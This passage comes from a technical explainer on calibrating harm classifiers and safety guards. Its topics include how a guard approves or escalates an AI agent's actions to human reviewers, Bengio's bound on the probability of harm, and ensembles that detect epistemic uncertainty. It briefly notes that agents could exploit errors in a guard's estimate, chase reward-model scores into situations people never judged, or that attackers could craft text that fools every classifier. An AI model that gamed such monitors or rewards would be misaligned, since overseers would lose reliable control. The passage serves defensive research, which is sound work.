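But the recall and FPR at each threshold stay the same, so a developer who has recorded them can work out every figure in the table and find the new threshold without calibrated scores. Both methods need an estimate of the new prevalence, and both fail if the harmful or harmless texts themselves change. The odds formula is better when someone needs the probability that a particular output is harmful, for instance to multiply it by a severity score.

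### When several classifiers feed one decision

Suppose the four-bin classifier looks for cyberattacks, and a second, well-calibrated classifier looks for requests about biological weapons and scores 400 outputs at 0.60. If reviewers sort everything by score, they will see those 400 before the 600 outputs that the first classifier scored 0.40, even though 90% of those 600 are harmful. A team with time to review only 400 outputs would find 240 harmful ones instead of 360. Even if each classifier ranks its own outputs perfectly, reviewers can't use the scores to rank one classifier's outputs against the other's.

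Two classifiers may also assess the same output for the same harm. If their errors are independent, both among harmful outputs and among harmless ones, their likelihood ratios multiply:

odds of harm = L₁ × L₂ × π / (1 − π)

At a prevalence of 1%, a calibrated score of 5% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 5.2. If two classifiers are independent and both give this score, the combined odds are 0.27, or a probability of about 22%. In the four-bin example, outputs with a raw score of 0.20 are unsafe 5% of the time. An engineer who treated two raw scores of 0.20 as probabilities would get 86%. Independence is a strong assumption. If one classifier were a copy of the other, it would add no evidence, and the right answer would still be 5%.

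Developers can instead learn how to combine the scores from labelled outputs that both classifiers have scored, as Anthropic did when it chose weights for its probe and classifier. This can also correct for errors the classifiers share, which multiplying the ratios would ignore. Instead of merging the queues, developers could give each classifier a share of the reviewers' time. But to divide that time well, they need to know how likely the next output from each classifier is to be harmful. A table showing how often outputs in each score range are harmful is a basic form of recalibration.

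### When people read the number

People also use scores for planning. If scores are calibrated, their sum is the expected number of harmful outputs. In the four-bin example, the raw scores add up to 10,560, more than ten times the actual number of harmful outputs, 1,000. In the two highest bins, the scores add up to 360, but 802 outputs are harmful. A manager who planned reviews from these sums would expect far too many harmful outputs overall, but fewer than half of those in the two highest bins. A reviewer who saw "0.40" beside a conversation might also reasonably assume it was probably harmless.

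Showing people a priority level and how often earlier cases at that level proved harmful would avoid the misunderstanding. The number they read would be calibrated even if the underlying scores were not.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) examines a system in which a person approves or rejects the actions of an AI agent, a program that can run commands, edit files and deploy software. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Many were deliberately difficult, such as a disguised deletion command or a harmless command that looked dangerous. Fixed rules scored the clear cases from 0 to 100, and a language model scored the rest. The system allowed actions that scored below a threshold and sent the others to the reviewer.

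The penalty was 1 for escalating a safe action, 5 for allowing an action that needed approval, and 50 for allowing one that should have been blocked. With Anthropic's smaller model Haiku as the scorer, escalating everything gave the lowest total penalty. With the stronger Sonnet, the guard could allow a small share of actions. The penalties made escalating all or most actions almost inevitable. Escalating all 42 safe actions added 42 to the total, while allowing a single action that should have been blocked added 49, since the penalty was 50 instead of the 1 for escalating it. Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would change the result.

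These costs are based on every review being equally reliable, however many the reviewer has already done. Turan simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. The table gives the share of dangerous actions that got past both the guard and the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when escalating everything |
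|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The benefit of escalating less follows from the assumed fatigue, and Turan did not measure it in real reviewers. But the simulation shows that the simple cost rule is incomplete. If each false alarm makes the next review less reliable, its cost rises with the number of flags, and even perfectly calibrated scores would lead to too many escalations unless the rule accounted for this. Turan found the best share to escalate by trying different thresholds on scores whose calibration nobody had tested, so the experiment supports paying attention to costs more than calibration.

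Requiring calibration also raises the question of whose labels the scores should match. Turan asked a language model to judge the actions as three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Scores calibrated to the pragmatic reviewer's labels would average 30% on this set, compared with 64% for the cautious reviewer's.

### Blocking actions by a bound on the probability of harm

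To set a threshold by trial and error, a developer needs examples of harm that got through. If an agent could do irreversible damage, the developer can't wait for enough of them. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose calculating an upper bound on the probability that an action will cause harm, and blocking the action if the bound is too high.

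They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions could understate the risk that member predicts. If the committee instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, the true probability can't be higher. Since some theories are more plausible than others, the method then leaves out those with too little support.

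Suppose three theories have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% given the evidence, and they predict a 1%, 2% and 50% chance of harm from an action. The weighted average is 6.2%, so a guard with a 10% limit would allow the action. One rule from Bengio and colleagues instead uses the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm. Here that is the third theory, and the guard would block the action because 50% exceeds its limit. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent observations from an unchanging source, the theory chosen this way predicts at least as much harm as the true one.

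Another rule does not require independent observations. It ranks the theories from most to least plausible and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm under any theory it keeps. In the example, the third theory's share is 10%, so the rule keeps it when α is 5%, and the bound is 50%. If α is raised to 20%, the rule drops that theory and the bound falls to 2%, which is less cautious than the average.

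The guarantee holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ if α is below δ times the true theory's prior probability. For example, with 1,024 theories that start out equally likely and δ at 5%, α has to be below 0.005%, so the rule can discard only theories with almost no support.

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules with 1,024 starting hypotheses in a simulated game. An agent pulled one of ten levers up to 25 times, collecting rewards, and the machine exploded if a reward was too large. With a very small α, the guard blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it seldom blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values of α did about as well as the simple average. Even a guard given the true probabilities allowed many explosions at a limit of 10% per action, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a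 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

A bound of this kind is deliberately too high, so it is not a calibrated score, but it must be a probability on an absolute scale, which a ranking can't provide. Nobody can check such probabilities against catastrophes that have never happened, which is a difficulty for advocates of calibration. The guarantee also relies on the true theory being among those considered, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to compute the bound for realistic systems, limit excessive caution, and stop an agent from exploiting errors in the estimate.

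*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would weigh competing explanations of the world and predict what follows from them. It also explains that over-confidence is especially dangerous when another system searches for the best action, because the search tends to find "false treasures", actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them. Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build the system. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the two governments are funding the next phase of its work. LawZero's *Research* page still describes guardrails for agents as an expected use of the system.

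*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed rule for such a guardrail. The system compares the probability of a specified harm if it releases an answer with the probability if it gives none, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a set amount or more. With the limit at 0.69, it would withhold any answer that doubled the odds. This rule would treat an increase from 0.1% to 0.2% about the same as one from 10% to 18%, whereas the cost rule would treat them very differently because the second adds about 80 times as much expected harm.

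Risks that are acceptable one at a time can also add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases added together, a one-in-a-million risk would become about 2%. A limit on each answer would miss this accumulation, and so would a threshold found by trial on single answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole system and suggest dividing it among the individual answers, but leave the details to future work. Their safety argument does not cover attempts to trick the system or errors caused by too little data or computation.

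### Calibrated enough for the choices at hand

Calibration doesn't have to be perfect to support good decisions. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) consider a company that sells predictions about skin disease to hospitals with different treatments and costs. A safety guard can also serve users with different options and costs. For instance, *ProbGuard* uses a model's next-token probabilities and doesn't need the model's internal activations, so developers could attach it to many models for uses its makers never considered.

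Zhao and colleagues call predictions *decision-calibrated* for a set of decisions if, for every cost table and decision rule in the set,

average cost expected from the predictions = average cost actually incurred

As a result, someone who picks the action with the lowest expected loss can't do better by switching to a rule designed for another loss function in the set. They also know their average loss in advance, which is useful when the true outcomes arrive late or never.

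For one fixed choice between flagging and passing, it is enough for the average score to match the share of harmful outputs, both among those flagged and among those passed. In the four-bin example, the cost rule passes the lowest bin, where 0.05% of outputs are harmful, and flags the other three, where 23.8% are harmful overall. Scoring every passed output 0.05% and every flagged output 23.8% would leave the flags unchanged and correctly predict the total cost of 4,008.

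The two numbers would not work for a different decision. Suppose the developer also wants to suspend a user's account when an output is more likely than not to be harmful. No output would qualify, since the higher number is 23.8%, yet the example contains 1,000 outputs of which about 80% are harmful. A developer who wants a safe-or-harmful score to work for every possible cost ratio still needs full calibration.

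Decision calibration saves more data when a classifier gives probabilities for many categories. The amount of data needed to check every combination of probabilities grows exponentially with the number of categories. Zhao and colleagues prove that, if users choose among a limited number of actions, the amount needed grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and categories. Their proof doesn't cover computation speed, and *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient in general. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a hospital couldn't promise an individual patient that their treatment decision had a low expected loss.

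Zhao and colleagues tested their method on images of skin lesions in seven categories. In an example where a hospital decides whether to treat, the actual losses from its decisions were generally much higher than those predicted from the classifier's probabilities. After correction, the two almost matched. Across 500 randomly generated loss functions with three possible actions, the correction made the predicted losses more accurate but reduced the actual losses only slightly. A simpler recalibration method had already improved the starting probabilities, so the comparison probably understates how much calibration can help a classifier as poorly calibrated as the one in the four-bin example.

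## The case for separating two kinds of uncertainty with ensembles

Even a perfectly calibrated score doesn't show why a classifier is uncertain. Suppose two outputs both score 0.5. One is a thriller scene in which a character vaguely describes poisoning a reservoir, and people who know the developer's policy well disagree about whether it breaks the rules. The other is a plain answer in a language that is rare in the training data, and anyone who reads the language could label it at once. More training examples would not settle the thriller scene, which needs a policy ruling or a person's judgement. For the foreign-language answer, the developer can collect labels in that language, use a stronger model, or hold the answer back until someone checks it.

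A thriller scene and a foreign-language answer that both score 0.5 get the same rank. Calibration doesn't separate them either, because if half of the thriller scenes and half of the foreign-language answers are harmful, 0.5 is the correct score for both groups. Supporters of ensembles propose training several classifiers for the same task and checking whether they disagree. The classifiers should all give scores close to 0.5 to familiar but ambiguous text, such as the thriller scene. Their scores can differ widely on unfamiliar text, such as the foreign-language answer, because the training data do little to determine the answer.

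In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give each answer a 50% chance in both cases, but a dictionary settles the second question. Uncertainty that more knowledge would remove is *epistemic*, and the kind that remains, as with the coin, is *aleatoric*. They accept that the difference may not matter to someone who has to decide immediately. Under the cost rule, a guard that can only flag or pass treats every calibrated 0.5 alike. The difference matters when the guard can also delay, refuse to decide or get more information.

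Whether uncertainty is aleatoric also depends on what the classifier can read. A classifier that sees only the answer "Mix them in a closed room" can't tell whether it is about paint or poison, no matter how many such answers it trains on, but the user's question might make this obvious. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, conclude that high aleatoric uncertainty calls for richer data about each case, while high epistemic uncertainty calls for more training examples of that kind.

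### How to build an ensemble

The classifiers in an ensemble, called its members, must differ or they could never disagree. The simplest method is to train one design several times on the same data with different random seeds, which change the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) reports good results from this method alone. Fine-tuning a guard from an existing language model provides less randomness, because every member starts from mostly the same weights.

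Another method gives each member its own *bootstrap sample*. From a set of N examples, the developer draws N at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. On average, a sample contains about 63% of the distinct examples. The members' disagreement then also reflects how much the scores depend on which examples were in the training data. But each member learns from fewer distinct examples, and neural networks usually do better with more.

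Jain and Bates measured how much of the disagreement within an ensemble comes from the random seed and how much from the choice of training data. They trained one ensemble on the full data and others on randomly reweighted versions of it, and found that the seeds accounted for most of the epistemic uncertainty. This helps explain why ensembles that vary only the seed work as well as they do, although they miss the uncertainty that comes from the choice of data.

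Training and running five full guard models takes about five times as much compute as one. A design that needs less compute puts several small classifiers, called heads, on top of one shared network. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, built such an ensemble to check individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. They gave the heads different random starting weights and penalised each head for moving far from its starting weights, which kept the heads from becoming too similar. Performance improved with the number of heads up to about 32.

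Activation probes suit ensembles because 32 linear probes take little more compute than one. But all the probes use the same activations. If the monitored model represents a harmful request and a harmless one in the same way, no probe can distinguish them, and the probes will agree.

Different kinds of classifiers are less likely to make the same mistakes. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compares a support vector machine, an older and much lighter type of classifier, with a neural network on the same prompts. Only 23% of their errors overlapped. But ensemble members of unequal quality need unequal weights. In *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, Wu and Gales (2021) combined four image-recognition designs, and the best weights ranged from 2% for the weakest to 49% for the strongest. The combination labelled 83.8% of images correctly, compared with 83.5% for the strongest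 design alone.

### Splitting the uncertainty into two parts

The usual way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty starts from *entropy*, which measures how uncertain a score is. For a score p, in bits,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at a score of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. If an ensemble has M members with scores p₁ to p_M and a mean score p̄, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + I

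The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members represents the aleatoric part. The remainder, I, represents the epistemic part. It is the *mutual information* between the label and the choice of member, which is how much learning which member to believe would reduce uncertainty about the label, on average.

The table applies the formula to five sets of scores from a four-member ensemble. The last column gives the variance of the scores, a simpler measure of disagreement.

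| Members' scores | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.98, 0.98 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.2304 |
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.80, 0.80 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.0900 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.327 | 0.290 | 0.037 | 0.0025 |

The first four ensembles all have a mean score of 0.5. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the situation in the first row to several doctors who each say they can't make a diagnosis, and the second row to doctors who give confident but contradictory diagnoses.

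A developer can calculate the value of distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a false alarm and a miss each carry a loss of 1, so either decision has an expected loss of 0.5 when the score is 0.5. If all four members correctly give a score of 0.5, a stronger model given the same text will also score it 0.5, and running that model won't reduce the expected loss. If two members give 0.02 and two give 0.98, the mean score is still 0.5, but a stronger model that can show which pair is right lowers the expected loss to 0.02. Running it is then worth up to 0.48.

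Variance gives a similar split without logarithms, since p̄(1 − p̄) equals the average of p_m(1 − p_m) plus the variance of the scores. In the second row this is 0.25 = 0.02 + 0.23. The two measures diverge for low scores. Jain and Bates prove that, with enough training data and a suitable model, mutual information is approximately

I ≈ variance / (2p(1 − p))

in units of 1.44 bits, where p is the true probability. The same variance therefore counts for more when p is close to 0 or 1. The last two rows of the table have equal variance, but the mutual information is five times as high in the bottom one.

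The choice between mutual information and variance matters for guards because harmful outputs are rare and most scores are low. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging an output is 4.8%. Ensemble members that score an output at 1% and 11% then disagree about whether to flag it, while members at 45% and 55% would both flag it. Mutual information is higher for the first pair, as a developer would want here, but variance is the same for both. However, neither measure reflects how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and with a threshold of 50% the developer would care more about the second pair.

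The split depends on how well calibrated each member's scores are. Suppose the members in the second row are over-confident and would score 0.20 and 0.80 if calibrated, as in the third row. The epistemic part would fall from 0.86 bits to 0.28, and most of the uncertainty would count as ambiguity. The mean score is 0.5 in both rows, so checking the calibration of the mean would not reveal the error. The problem is worse when members print only labels. If four guards each score a text at 0.55, they all print "unsafe", and the unanimous vote hides all of the ambiguity.

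### Why averaging makes calibrated scores under-confident

Most ensembles report the mean of their members' scores, which can understate the combined evidence. Suppose harmful and harmless outputs are equally common, and two calibrated classifiers that rely on independent evidence both score an output at 0.8. The mean is 0.8, but each score amounts to odds of 4 to 1 that the output is harmful, so together they support odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94.

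To see the effect on a whole set of outputs, suppose each classifier gives only the scores 0.8 and 0.2.

| Scores | Share of outputs | Average score | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 34% | 0.8 | 94.1% |
| One 0.8, one 0.2 | 32% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Both 0.2 | 34% | 0.2 | 5.9% |

Each classifier alone has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.80. Averaging their outputs gives an ECE of 9.6% and an AUROC of 0.90. Averaging therefore improves the ranking but worsens the calibration. A developer who needs only a filter can use the ensemble as it is, while one who needs probabilities has to recalibrate it first.

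Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, prove that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and too cautious, unless one forecast gets all the weight. They recommend correcting the average with a curve fitted to past outcomes.

A formula from Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, shows how large the effect is. They define a quantity D that is positive for over-confident scores, negative for under-confident ones and zero for calibrated ones. With y equal to 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for harmless ones, D is the average of (y − p)² − p(1 − p). For an ensemble with equal weights,

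D(average) = mean D of the members − 2V

where V is the variance of the members' scores, averaged over all outputs. So the variance that measures epistemic uncertainty also determines how much confidence the ensemble loses by averaging. In the example, V is 0.029, which gives a D of −0.058.

Averaging lowers confidence, so if the members are over-confident, as neural networks often are, it can improve calibration. This is probably why ensembles have a reputation for good calibration, but it depends on the drop in confidence offsetting the members' over-confidence. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of research on combining forecasts, notes that over-confident forecasts that differ little can still be over-confident after averaging. If the members are already under-confident, averaging makes calibration worse. Rahaman and Thiery tested networks trained on blended images, since this training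 tends to make scores under-confident. In one test with 100 image categories, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.9% for single models and 9.1% for the ensemble.

Wu and Gales give a related argument about confidence in the label. Each member is at least as confident in its own top label as in the ensemble's, so the ensemble can't be more confident on average than its members. If each member's average confidence equals its accuracy, an ensemble that is more accurate than its members must be under-confident. In their tests on images in 100 categories, combining calibrated members gave under-confident predictions for all three types of network they examined.

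Wu and Gales show that if each member's average score equals the share of harmful outputs, averaging the members' scores gives an ensemble with the same property. The sum of the ensemble's scores would therefore correctly forecast the number of harmful outputs.

### Recalibrating before or after averaging

*Temperature scaling*, a common form of recalibration, divides the logit of each score, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a constant T that the developer fits on labelled examples. A T below 1 moves scores away from 0.5. In the two-classifier example, recalibrating each classifier before averaging would change nothing, since both are already calibrated. Applying a T of 0.5 after averaging makes the ensemble perfectly calibrated. It doubles the logits, which turns 0.8 into 0.94 and 0.2 into 0.06 and leaves 0.5 unchanged.

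Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging the members' predictions first and then fitting one temperature. When training data were scarce, this halved the ECE on several image tasks compared with averaging alone. Wu and Gales found a smaller benefit from the order itself. For a small, old-fashioned network, the ECE was 3.2% when they fitted a temperature for each member before averaging and 2.2% when they fitted one afterwards. For the three stronger networks, the difference was at most 0.25 percentage points.

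An ensemble can also average the logits instead of the scores. Scores of 0.9 and 0.999 have a mean of 0.95, while the mean of their logits corresponds to a score of 0.99, so averaging logits gives a very confident member more influence. For two scores of 0.8, averaging the logits still gives 0.8, while adding the logits gives 0.94, the right answer in the two-classifier example. Members trained on the same examples are somewhere between independent and identical, and fitting a temperature on labelled data in effect estimates where.

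But one temperature applied to the mean can't distinguish two outputs that have the same mean, whatever the members' disagreement. It also can't repair a wrong split between the two kinds of uncertainty. Heiss and colleagues designed JUCAL, short for Joint Uncertainty Calibration, to adjust the two parts separately. For a safe-or-harmful classifier whose members have logits z_m with mean z̄, the formula is

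score = (1/M) Σ_m σ((z̄ + c₂(z_m − z̄)) / c₁)

where σ is the function that turns a logit back into a score. The constant c₁ is a temperature for all the members. The constant c₂ stretches or shrinks each member's distance from the mean logit, and so controls how much disagreement counts. At c₂ = 0 the formula averages the logits, and at c₂ = 1 it rescales each member and averages the scores. JUCAL tries many pairs of constants and keeps the one that gives the best probabilities on labelled examples.

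Suppose a two-member ensemble scores output A at 0.80 and 0.80, and output B at 0.65 and 0.99. With c₁ = 1, A's score is 0.80 for any c₂. B's score is 0.93 when c₂ is 0, 0.82 when it is 1 and 0.60 when it is 2. So B ranks above A until c₂ gives the disagreement between members enough weight to move B below A. A strictly increasing function of the mean score could never reverse their order. JUCAL can improve the ranking because it also uses the disagreement, which the mean leaves out.

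Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on image classifiers and on ensembles of language models that other researchers had fine-tuned to classify text. On the text tasks, it reduced the *negative log-likelihood*, a penalty that is especially large for confident errors, by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods. It also closed up to 40% of the gap between the AUROC and a perfect score of 1. On most of the text datasets, five models with JUCAL did better than 50 models with a single temperature and took about a tenth of the compute to run. The estimated epistemic uncertainty of the 50-model ensembles fell, as it should, when they had ten times as much training data.

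Rescaling the members before averaging also improved the AUROC consistently, even without any adjustment for disagreement, so c₂ does not account for all of the improvement in ranking. The tests used fairly large sets of labelled examples to fit the constants. A developer with only a few dozen confirmed cases of a rare harm would have much less evidence for fitting them, particularly if the members seldom disagreed about those cases.

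### Choosing what to label and what to send to people

The most direct use of epistemic uncertainty is choosing what to label, because a new label helps most where the classifier lacks knowledge. Duan and colleagues used their ensemble to pick which mathematics solutions to send to an expensive reasoning model for labelling. They sent a solution if any step up to the first apparent error had a mean score between 0.05 and 0.95 or a standard deviation across the heads' scores above 0.005. The resulting classifier used half the labels and was as good as one trained on all 100,000 solutions. Using both criteria worked better than either alone.

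The first criterion is called aleatoric, but it depends only on the mean score, which reflects total uncertainty in the entropy formula. The experiment therefore shows that disagreement adds useful information to the mean, but it is weaker evidence that the ensemble separated ambiguity from ignorance. Steps in a mathematics solution are also mostly right or wrong, while many moderation decisions have no agreed answer.

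Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, argue that when a task involves values, disagreement between ensemble members doesn't always reflect missing knowledge. They gave five copies of one language model different instructions, such as to prioritize preventing harm or protecting free expression. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove a comment and gave its reasons. If the reasons were similar but the decisions differed, Wawer and Chudziak treated the disagreement as a possible conflict of values that a person should resolve. If the reasons also differed, the cause could be missing context or a weak model.

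Wawer and Chudziak tried to identify which quarter of 1,000 comments from a hate-speech collection human labellers disagreed on most. Combining reasons and decisions gave an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for disagreement between decisions alone. The improvement is modest, and they acknowledge that it doesn't show why people disagreed. Their objection is strongest for ensemble members that have different instructions or learn from different groups' labels. Members that learn from the same labels and differ only in their random seeds have no conflicting values, so their disagreement more plausibly reflects questions the training data didn't settle.

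Disagreement among people also differs from the risk of a serious mistake. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap commercial classifier on 142,658 public comments, using the share of human raters who had called each comment toxic. When Yadav used the closeness of the classifier's main score to 0.5 to find the comments that divided raters most, the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Asking the classifier six narrower questions, such as whether the comment contained a threat or an insult, and averaging the entropies of the answers raised the AUROC to 0.75.

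Yet the main score was better for choosing which decisions to send to a person to reduce the total cost of errors and reviews. A platform looking for gaps in its policy would therefore send reviewers different comments than one trying to avoid expensive mistakes. The narrower questions also gave no advantage with classifiers built specifically to detect toxicity, whose main scores already reflected human disagreement.

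*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) takes a simpler approach to the same choice. It trains a second model to estimate how far to trust a language model's judgement, based on that language model's output, then weighs the cost of a mistake against the cost of a human review. This doesn't require separating the kinds of uncertainty, but the developer can't tell from the likelihood of an error whether more training data would help, or whether a reviewer would find the case any easier.

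### When an AI agent should hold back

Alignment researchers became interested in this distinction partly because of *reward models*, which learn from human judgements to score an AI agent's behaviour during training. An agent seeking high scores may reach situations unlike any that people have judged, where the scores are unreliable. If the reward model could also estimate how uncertain its scores are due to a lack of data, the agent could leave the decision to a person or choose a safer action, and developers could ask people to judge the most informative cases.

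Aleatoric uncertainty is a poor signal for deciding when an agent should stop. An agent that stopped whenever an outcome was uncertain would stop constantly in ordinary situations with well-understood odds. It should stop when it doesn't know the odds, which is what disagreement within an ensemble is meant to detect.

The same reasoning applies to a guard that approves an agent's actions. It could act on the highest score in an ensemble instead of the mean, treating the members like the competing theories in the proposal by Bengio and colleagues, or it could refer the action to a person whenever the scores are far apart. But training several classifiers doesn't ensure that any of them will detect the danger. They might all give a new kind of harm a low score, and an attacker could look for a text that fools them all.

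## Whether poor calibration can be corrected after training

A developer can adjust a classifier's scores after training. If a few hundred labelled outputs are enough to turn a good ranking into good probabilities, the developer can train for ranking and correct the scores afterwards. The first two positions would then differ little in practice. If the correction takes far more labels, or works only on the benchmark used to fit it, anyone who needs probabilities has to consider calibration when choosing a classifier.

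### A score that counts both kinds of error

The ECE is a poor test of a correction, since even a constant score of 0.01 gets an ECE of zero on the example data. The *Brier score* is sensitive to both calibration and ranking. With y equal to 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, it is the average squared gap between score and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ_i (s_i − y_i)²

Lower is better. The four-bin classifier gets 0.0155 and the constant classifier gets 0.0099, so by this measure the useless classifier wins.

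A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) shows why. If every output in bin b has the same score s_b, and π is the prevalence, then

Brier score = Σ_b (n_b/N)(s_b − f_b)² − Σ_b (n_b/N)(f_b − π)² + π(1 − π)

The first term, *reliability*, penalizes scores that differ from the observed frequencies, so a low value is good despite the name. The second, *resolution*, is larger when the classifier sorts outputs into groups with very different frequencies of harm. The third, *uncertainty*, depends only on prevalence. For the four-bin classifier, the sum is 0.0122 − 0.0066 + 0.0099 = 0.0155. For the constant classifier, the first two terms are zero.

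A strictly increasing function changes the scores s_b but not which outputs share a bin, so it can alter only the first term. A perfect correction would remove that term and lower the Brier score to 0.0033, a third of the constant classifier's. The four-bin classifier therefore has a worse Brier score than the constant classifier only because of poor calibration, which an engineer can correct.

The figure of 0.0033 depends on the frequencies in the example being exact. An engineer would have to estimate them from a sample. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that the decomposition then makes the score that recalibration can achieve look better than it is, because chance differences between bins count as resolution.

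### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

For a score s, the temperature scaling in the ensemble studies gives

corrected score = σ(logit(s) / T)

The engineer usually picks the temperature T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled examples. Dividing a logit by a positive T doesn't change its sign, so a score stays on the same side of 0.5. As a result, no temperature can calibrate a model that states a confidence above 0.5 for every answer but gets fewer than half of them right, as Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*.

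The four-bin classifier has the opposite problem. All its scores are below 0.5, yet most outputs in the top two bins are harmful. Setting T below 1 pushes every score towards zero. Setting T above 1 raises every score, but never past 0.5, and the lowest score is already far too high.

*Platt scaling*, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for support vector machines, adds a second constant. Applied to logits, it is

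corrected score = σ(a × logit(s) + b)

The constant b shifts all the logits by the same amount, so scores can cross 0.5. The ranking stays the same as long as a is positive. The table compares the best fit of each kind on the full example data.

| Correction | Lowest bin | Second bin | Third bin | Top bin | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 10.4% | 0.0155 |
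| Temperature, T = 0.37 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.9% | 0.0072 |
| Platt, a = 5.75, b = 5.1 | 0.0005 | 0.054 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.1% | 0.0034 |
| Observed frequencies | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.655 | 0.90 | 0% | 0.0033 |

Temperature scaling improves the ECE, but it lowers the top score from 0.40 to 0.25, even though 90% of the outputs with that score are harmful. The corrected scores add up to about 510 harmful outputs instead of 1,000. Platt scaling brings the scores within a few percentage points of the actual harmful rate in every bin except the third, where they are 10 points too low.

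Real models show the same difference. Shen asked 11 small language models for their confidence in answers to two sets of multiple-choice questions, and fitted each correction on 200 labelled questions. On school science questions, the smallest Gemma 3 model had an ECE of 68.7%, which the best temperature reduced to 26.2% and Platt scaling to 3.0%. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama 3.2 3B on one set of questions, where temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 56.8% to 30.2% and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.8%. On another set, the same model started at 17.6%, and temperature scaling reduced this to 2.1%, slightly better than the 2.6% from Platt scaling. A temperature is a single constant, which is enough when the only problem is that the scores are too spread out or too bunched around 0.5. These tests measured confidence in an answer rather than scores for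 harm, but the corrections work the same way.

### Boosted trees, an old case of good order and poor probabilities

Boosted trees add up the votes of many decision trees, each trained mainly on the cases that earlier trees got wrong. They tend to rank cases well but give scores too close to the middle. In *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012) attribute this to training, which reduces the margin on easy cases in order to separate those near the boundary more clearly. Correcting the scores with either Platt scaling or isotonic regression, a more flexible method, reduced the squared error by about 13%.

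Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, compared ten kinds of classifier on eight problems. They trained each classifier on 4,000 cases and fitted the calibration corrections on 1,000 others. Random forests, bagged trees and neural networks gave the best probabilities before correction, but boosted trees gave the best afterwards. This is some of the best evidence for judging classifiers by ranking, because a developer who had chosen by calibration alone before correction would have rejected boosted trees.

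The small neural networks of that time were already well calibrated, and correcting them made them slightly worse. A correction fitted on limited data adds some error of its own, so it helps only if it removes a larger error.

### Isotonic regression and the number of labels

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the frequency of harm never falls as the score rises. Among all non-decreasing functions m, it picks the one that minimises

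Σ_i (y_i − m(s_i))²

over the labelled examples. The standard procedure sorts the examples by score and starts with each in a group of its own. Whenever a group has a frequency of harm at least as high as the next group's, the procedure merges the two and gives both their joint frequency. It continues until the frequencies rise from each group to the next.

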